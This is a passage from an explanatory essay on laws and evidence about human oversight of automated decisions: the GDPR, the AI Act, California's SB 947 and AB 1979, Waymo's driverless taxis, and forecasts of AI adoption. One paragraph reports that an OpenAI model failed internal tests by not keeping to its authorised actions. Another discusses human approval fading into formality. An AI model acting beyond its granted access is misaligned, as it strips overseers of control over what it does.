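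Article 22 would achieve little if an employee could take a decision outside its scope just by clicking a button. Europe's data protection authorities said in their 2018 guidelines that a token gesture isn't enough. They said the reviewer should have the authority and competence to change the decision, and should consider all the relevant data.

Courts can still disagree about the same facts. When drivers challenged Uber for deactivating their accounts over suspected fraud, an Amsterdam court found in 2021 that Uber's staff had been sufficiently involved in the decisions. In 2023, the appeal court found that Uber hadn't shown that their involvement was much more than symbolic.

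### When a score counts as a decision

The EU's Court of Justice widened the scope of Article 22 in December 2023, in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A lender had refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA supplied a negative assessment. When the applicant asked how it had calculated the score, SCHUFA outlined its method but withheld the weights as a trade secret. It also argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

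The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, the lender's refusal might count as a human decision, and the applicant might not get an explanation of the score, because the lender usually couldn't give one and the agency, which could, would have no duty to. The German court that referred the case had found that a low score almost always led banks to refuse a consumer loan.

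The ruling matters for decision support in general because an organisation that sells a score may have to comply with Article 22 even when someone else refuses the application. The Court didn't say how much influence a score must have before a lender is relying on it "strongly". A high rate of agreement between the scores and the lender's decisions isn't enough to establish this, so a court would also need to know what else the lender considered.

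### A proposed change in the EU and a looser law in Britain

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as part of the Digital Omnibus, a package meant to simplify the EU's digital laws. The change would let an organisation rely on the contract exception even if a human could have made the decision. A loan applicant could no longer argue, as she can now, that a lender with human underwriters doesn't need to let software refuse her.

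In *The Digital Omnibus and EU data governance*, Domínguez de Olazábal (2026) objects that a company could justify automation simply by designing its service to depend on it. She works for European Digital Rights (EDRi), a network of campaign groups. The Commission argues that businesses need to know when they may automate, which the present wording leaves uncertain.

The change may not survive, as EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reports that an early compromise text among member states appeared to drop it. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* reports that the member states have since agreed their negotiating position, and that talks will start once the European Parliament has its own. Article 22 therefore remained unchanged in early October 2026.

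Britain has already loosened its restrictions on solely automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 lets organisations make most significant decisions by software alone, provided that they tell the people affected and let them comment, contest the decision and obtain human intervention. The Act keeps a general restriction only for decisions that use sensitive data. It treats a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement", and ministers can make regulations about what that means.

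A British lender that automates refusals must therefore give applicants a way to reach a human, whereas an EU lender must first show that one of the three exceptions applies. The British approach fits the argument that being heard requires a human only on appeal. But it depends on people appealing, and many won't.

### The AI Act's duty to design for oversight

Article 14 of the AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, applies to developers. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include software for hiring, dismissing and monitoring workers and for assessing whether people can repay a loan. The credit category excludes software that detects financial fraud. Developers must design a high-risk system so that the people who oversee it can:

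- understand what it can and can't do, and notice when it malfunctions,
- stay aware of automation bias,
- interpret its output correctly,
- disregard, override or reverse that output, and
- stop the system safely.

An overseer must be able to do these things, but nobody has to do them in any particular case. Article 14 requires more only for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other bodily features. For those systems, two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for some police and border work.

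A separate article requires the organisation that uses the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them. These conditions are sensible, but awareness of automation bias is a weak safeguard, since Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that training and instructions did not prevent the bias.

These duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU adopted a delay on 29 June 2026, according to the Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026). The Commission had proposed a delay whose length depended on certain conditions, but Parliament and the member states preferred fixed dates, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus On AI* (2026). The rules for listed uses, such as employment and credit, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for AI built into regulated products start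 on 2 August 2028. Most systems already on the market when the rules for them start will be exempt until their design changes significantly.

### California's duty to corroborate a dismissal

California's SB 947, the "No Robo Bosses Act", takes effect on 1 July 2027. Under the text in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), employers must not rely "solely" on an automated system when disciplining or dismissing an employee. If they rely "primarily" on its output, they must have a human corroborate the decision.

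The law doesn't define either word, and National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* (2026) predicts lawsuits over the meaning of "primarily". Suppose a supervisor has recorded several complaints about an employee, and a productivity score then confirms her view. The employer could fairly say it relied mainly on the supervisor. That claim would be much harder to make if nobody had concerns until the score appeared.

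The reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, managers' evaluations, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer must not use it for the decision.

The choice between the two kinds of evidence weakens the law considerably. The June draft required an independent investigation, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947* (2026). Under the final text, a reviewer can check the software's conclusion against the software's own data. That check would catch an arithmetic error, but it probably wouldn't reveal a fact missing from the data.

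An employer that relied primarily on the system must also give the employee a separate notice in plain language when it tells her the decision. The notice has to state that:

- the employer relied primarily on an automated system,
- a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output,
- she can contact a named person for more information, including about her right to a description of her data, and
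- the employer may not retaliate against her for using her rights.

If she asks, the employer must give her a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data that the system used. The employer no longer has to give her the system's output or the name of the company that made the system, both of which the June draft required.

California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a civil penalty of $500 per violation. Once they show that an employer used a system for the decision, the employer has to prove that it didn't rely primarily on the system, or that it followed the rules. The clause that sets this burden of proof refers to "a disciplinary or deactivation decision", though the rest of the law refers to discipline and termination. "Deactivation" looks like a remnant of an earlier draft, and an employer might use the wording to argue that the clause doesn't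 cover dismissals.

### Why the governor vetoed the first version

A broader bill, SB 7, passed the legislature in September 2025. It would also have required employers to tell workers when they used automated systems for hiring and promotion, and to announce a new system at least 30 days in advance, according to Law360's *Calif. Legislators OK Requiring Oversight Of Workplace AI*. It covered independent contractors as well as employees.

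Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 7 that October. In his veto message, which the Assembly committee quotes, he accepted that these systems could harm workers but objected to "unfocused notification requirements" for businesses that used "even the most innocuous tools". He also thought the bill's limits on customer ratings would stop employers from using those ratings to reward good staff.

SB 947 left out the advance notice and the limits on ratings. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators narrowed it further as it went through the legislature. They excluded contractors and removed the right to a copy of the last 12 months of data and a worker's right to sue for damages. According to the National Law Review, employees may still try to bring claims under a separate California law that lets them enforce the labour code.

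### California's rule for health care

AB 1979, which Newsom signed the same day, reserves certain clinical work for licensed professionals. It should take effect on 1 January 2027, the usual date for new California laws. According to the text in GovBuddy's *AB 1979* (2026), hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices must not let AI independently perform a clinical function that requires a licence, or direct unlicensed staff in performing one. They must also take reasonable steps to ensure that a licensed professional "retains the ability to exercise independent professional judgment" when software informs a patient's care. The rule does not cover appointment reminders and similar messages.

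The ban depends on other laws to define which functions need a licence. The Medical Board of California's *Legislative Analysis* (2026) explains that California already lets only licensed humans practise medicine. A Californian clinic therefore probably couldn't copy the later phases of Utah's pilot, in which AI would renew prescriptions before any doctor had seen them. It is less clear whether a clinic could use software to screen photographs of the eye without a clinician, which may depend on whether the state regards the result as a diagnosis.

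Earlier drafts of the bill were stricter. The California Nurses Association, the union that sponsored the bill, described the March version in *A.B. 1979* (2026) as a ban on using AI for any health care activity that needs a licensed professional's clinical judgement. The California Hospital Association agreed that AI should support professionals rather than replace them, but said that version would stop hospitals from using any AI tool in work that involved professional judgement. According to the Medical Board of California, the April draft instead barred clinical decisions based solely on software and required a professional to exercise independent judgement when approving a decision based on the software's output.

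Under the final law, the professional only has to keep the ability to exercise that judgement. A doctor who accepts every recommendation without reading the file still has that ability, so her hospital might comply. The bill's author, Mia Bonta, had said that a human in the loop was no panacea. She cited a 2023 study in which clinicians' diagnostic accuracy fell from 73% to 62% when they received advice from a systematically biased model.

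### A dismissal approved in thirty seconds

Suppose a warehouse's attendance software flags a woman for dismissal after nine absences in two months. A manager reads the summary and approves the dismissal in thirty seconds, without opening her personnel file, which shows she was on approved medical leave.

| Where she works | Rule | Effect on the dismissal |
|---|---|---|
| Germany | GDPR, Article 22 | Probably unlawful if the approval was only a token |
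| Germany, from December 2027 | AI Act, Article 14 | The quick approval isn't itself a breach |
| England | Data (Use and Access) Act | Probably allowed if she can get a human review, unless the software used health data |
| California, from July 2027 | SB 947 | Allowed if the manager corroborated the flag |
| California | AB 1979 | Doesn't apply |
| Nevada | None of these | Other employment law only |

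In Germany, she could argue that nobody can consider all the relevant data in thirty seconds. If a court agreed, the employer would need one of the three exceptions. The employer would struggle to show that software had to make the dismissal decision without a human when a manager was available, and data protection authorities doubt that employees can freely consent to something their employer wants. The SCHUFA ruling might also help her, because the manager drew strongly on the flag. But that case concerned a score from an outside agency, and a court might not apply it to a company's own software.

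A courier who worked through an app would have a simpler claim. The EU's directive on platform work, which member states must implement by 2 December 2026, requires a human to make any decision to end a platform worker's contract or close her account.

The AI Act would treat the warehouse software as high-risk. Its developer would be in breach if the software gave the manager no way to reject a flag, and the employer would be in breach if the manager lacked the training or authority to do so. But if the software was well designed and a properly trained manager rushed the decision, the worker would have little to complain about under Article 14.

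Under English law, whether a human had to decide would depend on what the software recorded. If it only counted absences, the employer could have let it decide without the manager, provided that the employer gave the employee a way to challenge the result. If it used the medical reason for each absence, it would be processing health data, and the employer would have to meet much stricter conditions.

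In California, the manager could say that he checked the attendance log and found nine absences. The law sets no minimum time for a review and doesn't require him to open the personnel file. National Law Review's *California Enacts Two New AI in Employment Bills* (2026) gives a similar example, but there the reviewer reads the file and finds that the employee was on protected leave, so the employer can't use the flag. SB 947 also forbids using a system to break other employment laws, so dismissing her because of protected leave would be unlawful even if the manager had checked the log carefully. She would at least learn from the notice that software was involved, and a description of her data might show that the software had counted her leave as absence.

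AB 1979 would apply only if a clinic was involved. For example, if assessing whether an injured worker was medically fit to lift boxes required a licence, a clinic at the warehouse couldn't let AI make that assessment alone.

Which law applies depends more on where the worker is than on where the employer has its head office. A US company that monitored staff in a German warehouse would have to comply with the GDPR, and the AI Act also covers foreign companies whose systems produce output for use in the EU.

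### Too much law or too little?

Business groups opposed SB 947 because they expected it to burden small firms, regulate low-risk software and lead to expensive lawsuits. The coalition that the Assembly committee quotes also argued that it would discourage tools that could reduce bias in managers' decisions. These objections were stronger against SB 7 and the June draft, which reached well beyond discipline and dismissal. In the final version, the duty to corroborate applies only when an employee may be disciplined or lose her job.

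By a rough calculation, compliance seems affordable, but the penalty also seems low. If a proper review takes 45 minutes of a manager's time at $60 an hour, it costs $45, so an employer with 2,000 such decisions a year would spend $90,000. An employer that skipped the reviews and paid one $500 penalty for each violation the state caught would save money if the state caught fewer than 9% of them. Public prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which would change the calculation for an employer that expected them to sue.

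Another objection is that requiring a human reviewer might make decisions worse, since people often do so when they overrule an accurate algorithm. SB 947 partly avoids this problem because its reviewer can only block the use of an output against an employee, and can't use the review to dismiss someone the software didn't flag. Wrongly overruling the software matters less if a wrongful dismissal does much more harm than keeping a poor worker for another month.

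Critics who want stronger rules have better evidence for their main complaint, that a law can require human review without requiring the review to be useful. The monitors in Sele and Chugunova's experiment had only the facts the model had used, and they failed to find its worst errors. SB 947 also allows reviewers to rely only on the facts the software used. The independent investigation in the June draft would have addressed this directly. A cheaper alternative would be to require reviewers to consult at least one source the software hadn't used.

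### Is there evidence that these laws work?

As of October 2026, SB 947, AB 1979 and the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems had not taken effect, so nobody could measure their results. Article 22 has a longer record, but it consists mainly of individual disputes. The Uber and SCHUFA cases show that people who go to court can win, but not how many organisations have improved their decisions or how many have merely added an employee who approves them without review.

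Since July 2023, a related law in New York City has required employers to publish a bias audit if they use certain automated tools in hiring or promotion. In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers and found audits from only 18. Many of the others may not have broken the law, because it covers only tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers mostly judge for themselves whether theirs do. An employer in California could similarly decide that it never relies "primarily" on its software, and so send no notices.

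SB 947 makes this riskier for employers by putting the burden of proof on them, but only after someone has shown that they used an automated system. A dismissed employee who receives no notice may never suspect that one was used. The law also doesn't require employers to report how many flags their reviewers reject, so the Labor Commissioner would have to investigate to learn whether the reviews change anything.

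## How far is automated decision-making likely to spread?

Automated decision-making is likely to spread furthest where people agree on the goal, mistakes show up quickly, and someone can test the system and cover the losses when it fails. Driverless taxis meet most of these conditions on city streets, but not yet on freeways. General-purpose AI models make it possible to automate many more decisions, but they are harder to check than the systems built for aircraft. Forecasters disagree about how much that will slow their use.

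### What governs the spread

To automate a decision, engineers need a goal that the people affected share. Otherwise, any cost function they write will favour some of those people over others. Two crews at risk of colliding both want to avoid it, but an employer and the worker it may dismiss want different things, and a judge passing sentence has to balance punishment, public safety and mercy.

Fast and reliable feedback shows whether an automated system works. A driverless taxi company learns about a crash almost at once and can study the recording. Courts lack this feedback about the people they jail, because they cannot observe what those people would have done if released.

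If people can reverse its mistakes, an organisation can start using an automated system before the evidence is complete and learn from use. For example, diabetic eye screening is repeated every year, so a later screening can correct an earlier mistake.

The range of situations also has to be small or regular enough to test in advance. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles, Part II* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports tests of an open-source driving system in simulation and on a test track. The system had six of the 14 driving skills tested for and crashed about three times per 1,000 miles, roughly 1,000 times the average human rate. Such tests can keep a bad system off the road. They also show that one company's good record is weak evidence about another company's software.

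Someone has to be liable for an automated system's mistakes, since whoever pays for them has a reason to find them. A company that owns its driverless taxis can't easily blame the passenger. Insurers can also price the risk once they have claims to study. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites a study of 25.3 million miles driven by Waymo, the leading US robotaxi company. The study found 92% fewer injury claims than for human drivers overall, and 90% fewer than for people driving recent cars.

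An automated system has to save enough to repay the cost of building, testing and defending it. Suppose that cost is 20 million. A lender with two million applications a year recovers it within a year if the system saves 10 on each. A court system that passes 5,000 sentences a year would have to save 4,000 on each to do the same, and it would still need judges for the trials.

Finally, customers, voters or a profession can stop or block a system even if it works. Driverless taxis, for example, affect people on the street who, unlike the passengers, haven't agreed to use them. Austin's school district asked Waymo to keep its cars away while children were getting on and off buses. The district says the company refused, according to CBS News' *U.S. expands investigation into Waymo over robotaxis driving around stopped school buses* (2025).

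| Condition | Collision avoidance | Driving | Prescription renewal | Dismissal | Sentencing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreed goal | Yes | Mostly | Mostly | No | No |
| Feedback | Seconds | Fast for crashes, slow for deaths | Weeks or months, often missing | Poor | Years, often missing |
| Reversible | No | A wrong turn is, an injury isn't | Usually, if someone notices | Partly | Not for time served |
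| Testable situations | Yes | Within mapped areas | For a short list of drugs | Hardly | Hardly |
| Who bears liability | Manufacturer and airline | Fleet owner | Unsettled between company and doctor | Employer | Rarely anyone |
| Saving from removing the person | None, the pilot is still there | Large | Large | Small per case | Small |
| Public consent | High | Divided | Disputed by doctors | Low | Very low |

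The table's entries are judgements, and a decision doesn't need to do well on every row to be automated. Nobody can reverse a mid-air collision, but the physics is so regular that engineers could test collision-avoidance systems thoroughly. Automated dismissal of workers does badly on most rows but may spread anyway, because an employer can buy the software without asking anyone, and the worker bears much of the harm from a mistake. Organisations can still automate decisions under poor conditions, though disputes and reversals are then more likely.

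### The safety record of driverless taxis

Driverless taxis are the leading civilian case of removing the human operator. By June 2026, Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, according to Waymo's *Safety Impact*, the company's own analysis. It estimates that human drivers covering the same distance in the same places would have had about 58 crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. Its cars had about three, a reduction of 95%. Crashes with any reported injury were 82% lower, but the reduction depended heavily on the type of crash:

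| Injury crashes | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Between vehicles at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle hitting another from behind | 169 | 88 |
| With a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Involving a single vehicle | 72 | 2 |
| With a cyclist | 65 | 9 |

These figures count every crash, whoever was at fault. Rear-end crashes fell least, probably because careful driving can keep a car from hitting others but does much less to keep it from being hit from behind.

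The comparison group is everyone who drives on those streets, including people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone, so the analysis shows that Waymo's cars are safer on average than the drivers they replace, but not that they are safer than a sober, attentive driver. Waymo also raised the estimated injury crash rate for human drivers to account for the estimated 32% of injury crashes that aren't reported to the police. Without that adjustment, the reduction would be about 74% instead of 82%, so the main result doesn't depend on it.

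An independent study reached a similar conclusion from fewer miles. *Rise of the machines*, published in July 2026 by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by insurers, found that Waymo's driverless cars had 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police. They hit another vehicle from behind 91% less often, and other vehicles hit them from behind 40% less often. The study covered 50 million driverless miles and only 64 crashes, according to IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people*. The researchers couldn't calculate a rate for Waymo's competitors because mileage figures were available only for Waymo.

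Empty cars complicate the injury figures. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026), a preprint that compares the mix of crashes rather than their rate, reports that 52% of driverless crashes involved a taxi with no passenger. Jang estimates that this explains about 42% of the gap between driverless and human crashes in how often someone is injured. Waymo replies that airbags go off whether or not anyone is inside, and crashes that set off an airbag also fell by 82%. That is a good answer to the suspicion that the cars crash as often as people do, but some of the reduction in injuries probably still comes from empty seats.

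Waymo's analysis leaves out freeways, and the company says it hasn't driven far enough to compare deaths. If human drivers had one fatal crash every 100 million miles, an equally safe fleet would still have about a 7% chance of driving 271 million miles without one.

### The people who advise the cars

Waymo's cars can request advice from a remote agent when the software has low confidence about what to do, but the agent doesn't steer. The agents are neither in the loop nor on the loop in the usual sense, since they don't approve each decision or watch each car. In February 2026, about 70 agents were on duty at any time for 3,000 vehicles, according to Waymo (2026).

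That ratio of one agent to 43 cars suggests the cars rarely need help, but it would also allow for frequent help. The fleet drove about four million miles a week, or 24,000 an hour. If each question took a minute, 70 agents could answer 4,200 an hour, or one every six miles or so. The true figure may be far lower, but all seven companies that US Senator Edward J. Markey asked refused to disclose how often their staff intervene, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, from his office. Markey's office also criticises Waymo for basing half its agents overseas, where messages take 250 milliseconds to arrive instead of 150. The delay matters less for an agent who answers questions than for one who drives remotely, which Tesla allows at up to 10 miles an hour.

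An agent can also make the decision worse. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus that was picking up children. It sent an agent in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the bus's stop arms were still out. Five human drivers also passed the bus, according to the NTSB's preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

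Waiting would have delayed the empty car by a minute, while passing could have killed a child. Under the threshold rule, the car should therefore have moved only if it was almost certain that no bus was loading, and one person's answer seems too little evidence for that certainty. Waymo told Markey the following month that its software can reject an agent's suggestion, but the software did not do so in Austin.

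### Failures that the averages miss

A self-driving car that illegally passes a school bus doesn't appear in crash statistics unless it hits someone. By December 2025, officials in Austin and Atlanta had counted 26 such violations by Waymo cars. If one pass in 5,000 hit a child, the 26 violations would add about 0.005 expected injuries, too little to show up in any average. Parents still have good reason to object before a child is hurt.

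Waymo recalled about 3,000 cars that month to fix the fault. In November 2026, the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration began examining whether the fix had worked, because most of the violations happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The company says it has received no citations since March, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026).

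Waymo paused freeway rides in May 2026 after its cars drove into construction zones, recalled about 3,800 vehicles in June and resumed the rides in July, according to Engadget's *Waymo is pausing all freeway rides* (2026). On 5 November, three of its cars entered a closed construction zone in California. The next day, another tried to pass police vehicles that were slowing traffic. California banned the company's driverless cars from its freeways on 11 November, calling the cars an "imminent hazard to public safety" (Kelety, 2026, *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California*). Waymo said the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions. It also suspended freeway rides in other states.

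Three cars made the same mistake in the same place because they run the same software. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, groups of Waymo's taxis likewise stopped at junctions across the city. A fleet can fail all at once, which separate drivers seldom do. But one good update can also correct every car, which no driver training campaign could match.

Incident counts can mislead in the other direction. The Los Angeles Times' *California DMV bars Waymo from driving on freeways* (2026) reports that Waymo's crashes in Los Angeles tripled in a year as it added cars, while its crash rate per mile was falling. A single collision can also be hard to interpret. In January 2026, a Waymo car in Santa Monica hit a child who ran out from behind a parked vehicle near a school, causing minor injuries. According to Thubron's *NHTSA opens investigation into Waymo after robotaxi hits child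 near school*, the company says the car braked from 17 miles an hour to 6, and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14. The human figure comes from a model that Waymo cites, and a careful driver might have been going slower outside a school at drop-off time.

California's treatment of Waymo suggests that regulators may expand or restrict automated driving one type of road at a time. The state closed its freeways to Waymo but let it keep driving on city streets, where its record is much better.

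### What general-purpose models change

People had to write down the goal before they could build the aircraft systems and the software that runs power grids, but they can use a large language model without doing this. An agency can give it a claimant's letter, ten pages of policy and the question of whether the hardship is exceptional, and it will produce an answer with reasons. Cost is also less of a barrier, because the developer has already paid to build the model. A court or a small employer that could never afford its own system can use one for very little money.

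In exchange, the agency loses the guarantees that came with a specified model. The designers of ACAS X could state the penalty for an alert, calculate the best action for every situation in the table, and compare the results with a mathematical proof. Nobody can list every letter a claimant might write, and no stated number shows how a language model weighed a wrong refusal against a wrong payment. A bank that doubles the cost of a miss in the threshold rule knows exactly how the threshold will move, whereas an agency that tells a language model to be more lenient has to test how its decisions change.

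Jang's crash study included a small test of this kind. Jang used Claude Sonnet 4.6, Anthropic's language model, to judge from written criteria whether a reasonable person would have reported each crash to the police. To check the model's consistency, Jang altered 50 of the crash descriptions in controlled ways. Adding a fact listed in the criteria, such as an injury, raised the rating in 94% to 100% of cases. But changes that were irrelevant under the criteria also altered the rating in about 18% of cases, and renaming the company did so in 14%. An official whose decisions changed that often because of an irrelevant name would soon face complaints. Newer models may do better, and 50 descriptions is a small sample.

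The model was much better at finding plain facts. It correctly identified the severity of injuries in 98% of the cases Jang could check, but the type of crash in only 74%. An agency could therefore use a language model to extract the dates and amounts from a file, then apply a fixed rule to make the decision. That would restore much of the earlier ability to test decisions, but only for those that a rule can express.

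The newest systems can also carry out long tasks. METR, an organisation that tests AI models, measures how long a task can be, in hours of a skilled person's work, for a model to complete it with a 50% success rate. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), it put this at 16 hours or more for Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, compared with a few minutes for GPT-4 in 2023. A 50% success rate is a very low standard for deciding someone's benefits. Help Net Security reported in September 2026 that people had to intervene in over half of the four- to eight-hour tasks that OpenAI's agents completed successfully.

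An agent may also do something nobody asked for. Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI shelved the planned October 2026 release of GPT-6.1 Astra after internal tests in which the model did not reliably keep to the actions it was authorised to take. ACAS X can't have this problem because its table contains only a few kinds of advice to a pilot, whereas an agent with access to a payments system can do whatever that access allows. These were OpenAI's own tests of one model, so they can't show how common the fault is, but they suggest that organisations should limit an agent's access to other software rather than rely on instructions alone.

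### Slow adoption, rapid substitution or fading influence

Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *AI as Normal Technology*, expect AI to change high-stakes work over decades. They treat progress in AI methods, the development of useful products and the widespread use of those products as separate steps. Factories took decades to benefit fully from electric motors because owners had to redesign the buildings and the work around them. Adoption is slower still for high-stakes decisions, since an organisation can often discover whether a system is reliable only by trying it cautiously in the real setting. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a widely used tool for predicting sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, which did well in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of cases in a hospital.

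Much of the recent evidence fits this view. Waymo opened its driverless service to the public in 2020 but still can't use California's freeways. Doctors in Utah's pilot were still approving every renewal in October 2026, and OpenAI held back a model it could have sold. But these cases all involved a regulator or a cautious developer, and there may be neither when a manager asks a chatbot which of her staff to dismiss.

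The case for rapid substitution is that better AI will remove the delays. *Situational Awareness* (2024), by the former OpenAI researcher Aschenbrenner, argued that earlier tools spread slowly because companies had to rebuild their work around them. Companies would not have to do this for an AI system that could join like a remote employee, reading the same messages and using the same programs. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) suggested that, if present trends hold, AI could by 2027 do tasks that take a person weeks. Competition would then push reluctant companies to follow. Growth can also speed up after a slow start, as it has with driverless taxis. About a third of all Waymo's driverless miles came in the first half of 2026.

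This argument is strong on the cost of reorganising but weak on the need for proof. A newly hired doctor also fits into an existing hospital, but she arrives with a licence, a record and personal liability. An AI system that could do her work would still lack all three until somebody created equivalents. Both sides could be right about different decisions. AI could replace people quickly in private office work but be adopted slowly where a regulator demands evidence.

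Kulveit and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, raise a different possibility, in which people lose influence without anyone formally taking it away. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Governments and companies serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because these institutions need them as workers, taxpayers and officials.
2. If AI does that work more cheaply, institutions will need people less.
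3. Competition punishes any institution that keeps slower human decisions.
4. Votes and signatures may continue, but with less behind them, and the institutions may drift away from what people want.

An official's approval could become a formality in much the same way. An agency might begin with officials who read each file. As the software improves, the agency gives them more cases, hires fewer people who could decide without the software, and plans its budget around the new speed. Eventually the service would halt if the officials refused to sign, so they would still sign every decision but could no longer realistically say no.

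The second and fourth steps of the argument are open to doubt. Many states look after pensioners and disabled people whose work they don't need. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that these groups have relatives and fellow voters whose work the state does need. The argument is hard to test because nobody has seen a state that no longer needs its citizens' work. There is better evidence for its account of how human approval becomes a formality, from cases such as Cigna's reported bulk refusals.

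### How an earlier forecast turned out

In *Autonomy Research for Civil Aviation* (2014), a committee of the US National Research Council envisaged that single-pilot flights would become "a viable option for air carriers" and that passenger aircraft might eventually need no pilot on board. It also expected the first routine commercial use of unmanned aircraft to involve small drones flying under rules like those for model aircraft.

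The prediction about drones was right. In 2016, the FAA introduced general rules for small commercial drones, which normally kept them below 400 feet and within sight of the person flying them. Airliners still have two pilots, but the committee set no date for its larger vision, so twelve years without single-pilot airliners don't prove it wrong. Regulators are also still moving in that direction. AVweb (2026) reports that the American and European agencies agreed in June to introduce automated cockpit technology faster.

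The committee's caution has held up best. It warned that designing, testing and certifying such systems might cost as much as would be saved by needing fewer skilled people, and the later European study of reduced crews also predicted little economic benefit under current rules. The forecast has done well where a failure would destroy a cheap machine, but it has yet to come true where a failure could kill hundreds of passengers. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view, although one forecast about an unusually cautious industry is limited evidence.

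### What to watch for

Over the next few years, some observations would favour one view over the others:

- **Slow adoption:** AI models improve greatly, but airliners keep two pilots, and driverless taxis and prescribing software still need a separate trial for each new type of road or drug.
- **Rapid substitution:** large insurers, lenders or public agencies hand over whole categories of serious decisions within a year or two of a model becoming able to make them, regulators accept general evidence about the model, and independent audits find no rise in serious mistakes.
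- **Fading influence:** officials still sign every decision but spend less time on each, catch fewer errors, and can't keep the service running when the software fails.

If officials override the software less often, the software may have improved or the officials may have become less careful. Planting errors can help to show which has happened. If officials used to catch 60 of every 100 planted errors and now catch 20, their approval is much weaker evidence that a decision is sound.
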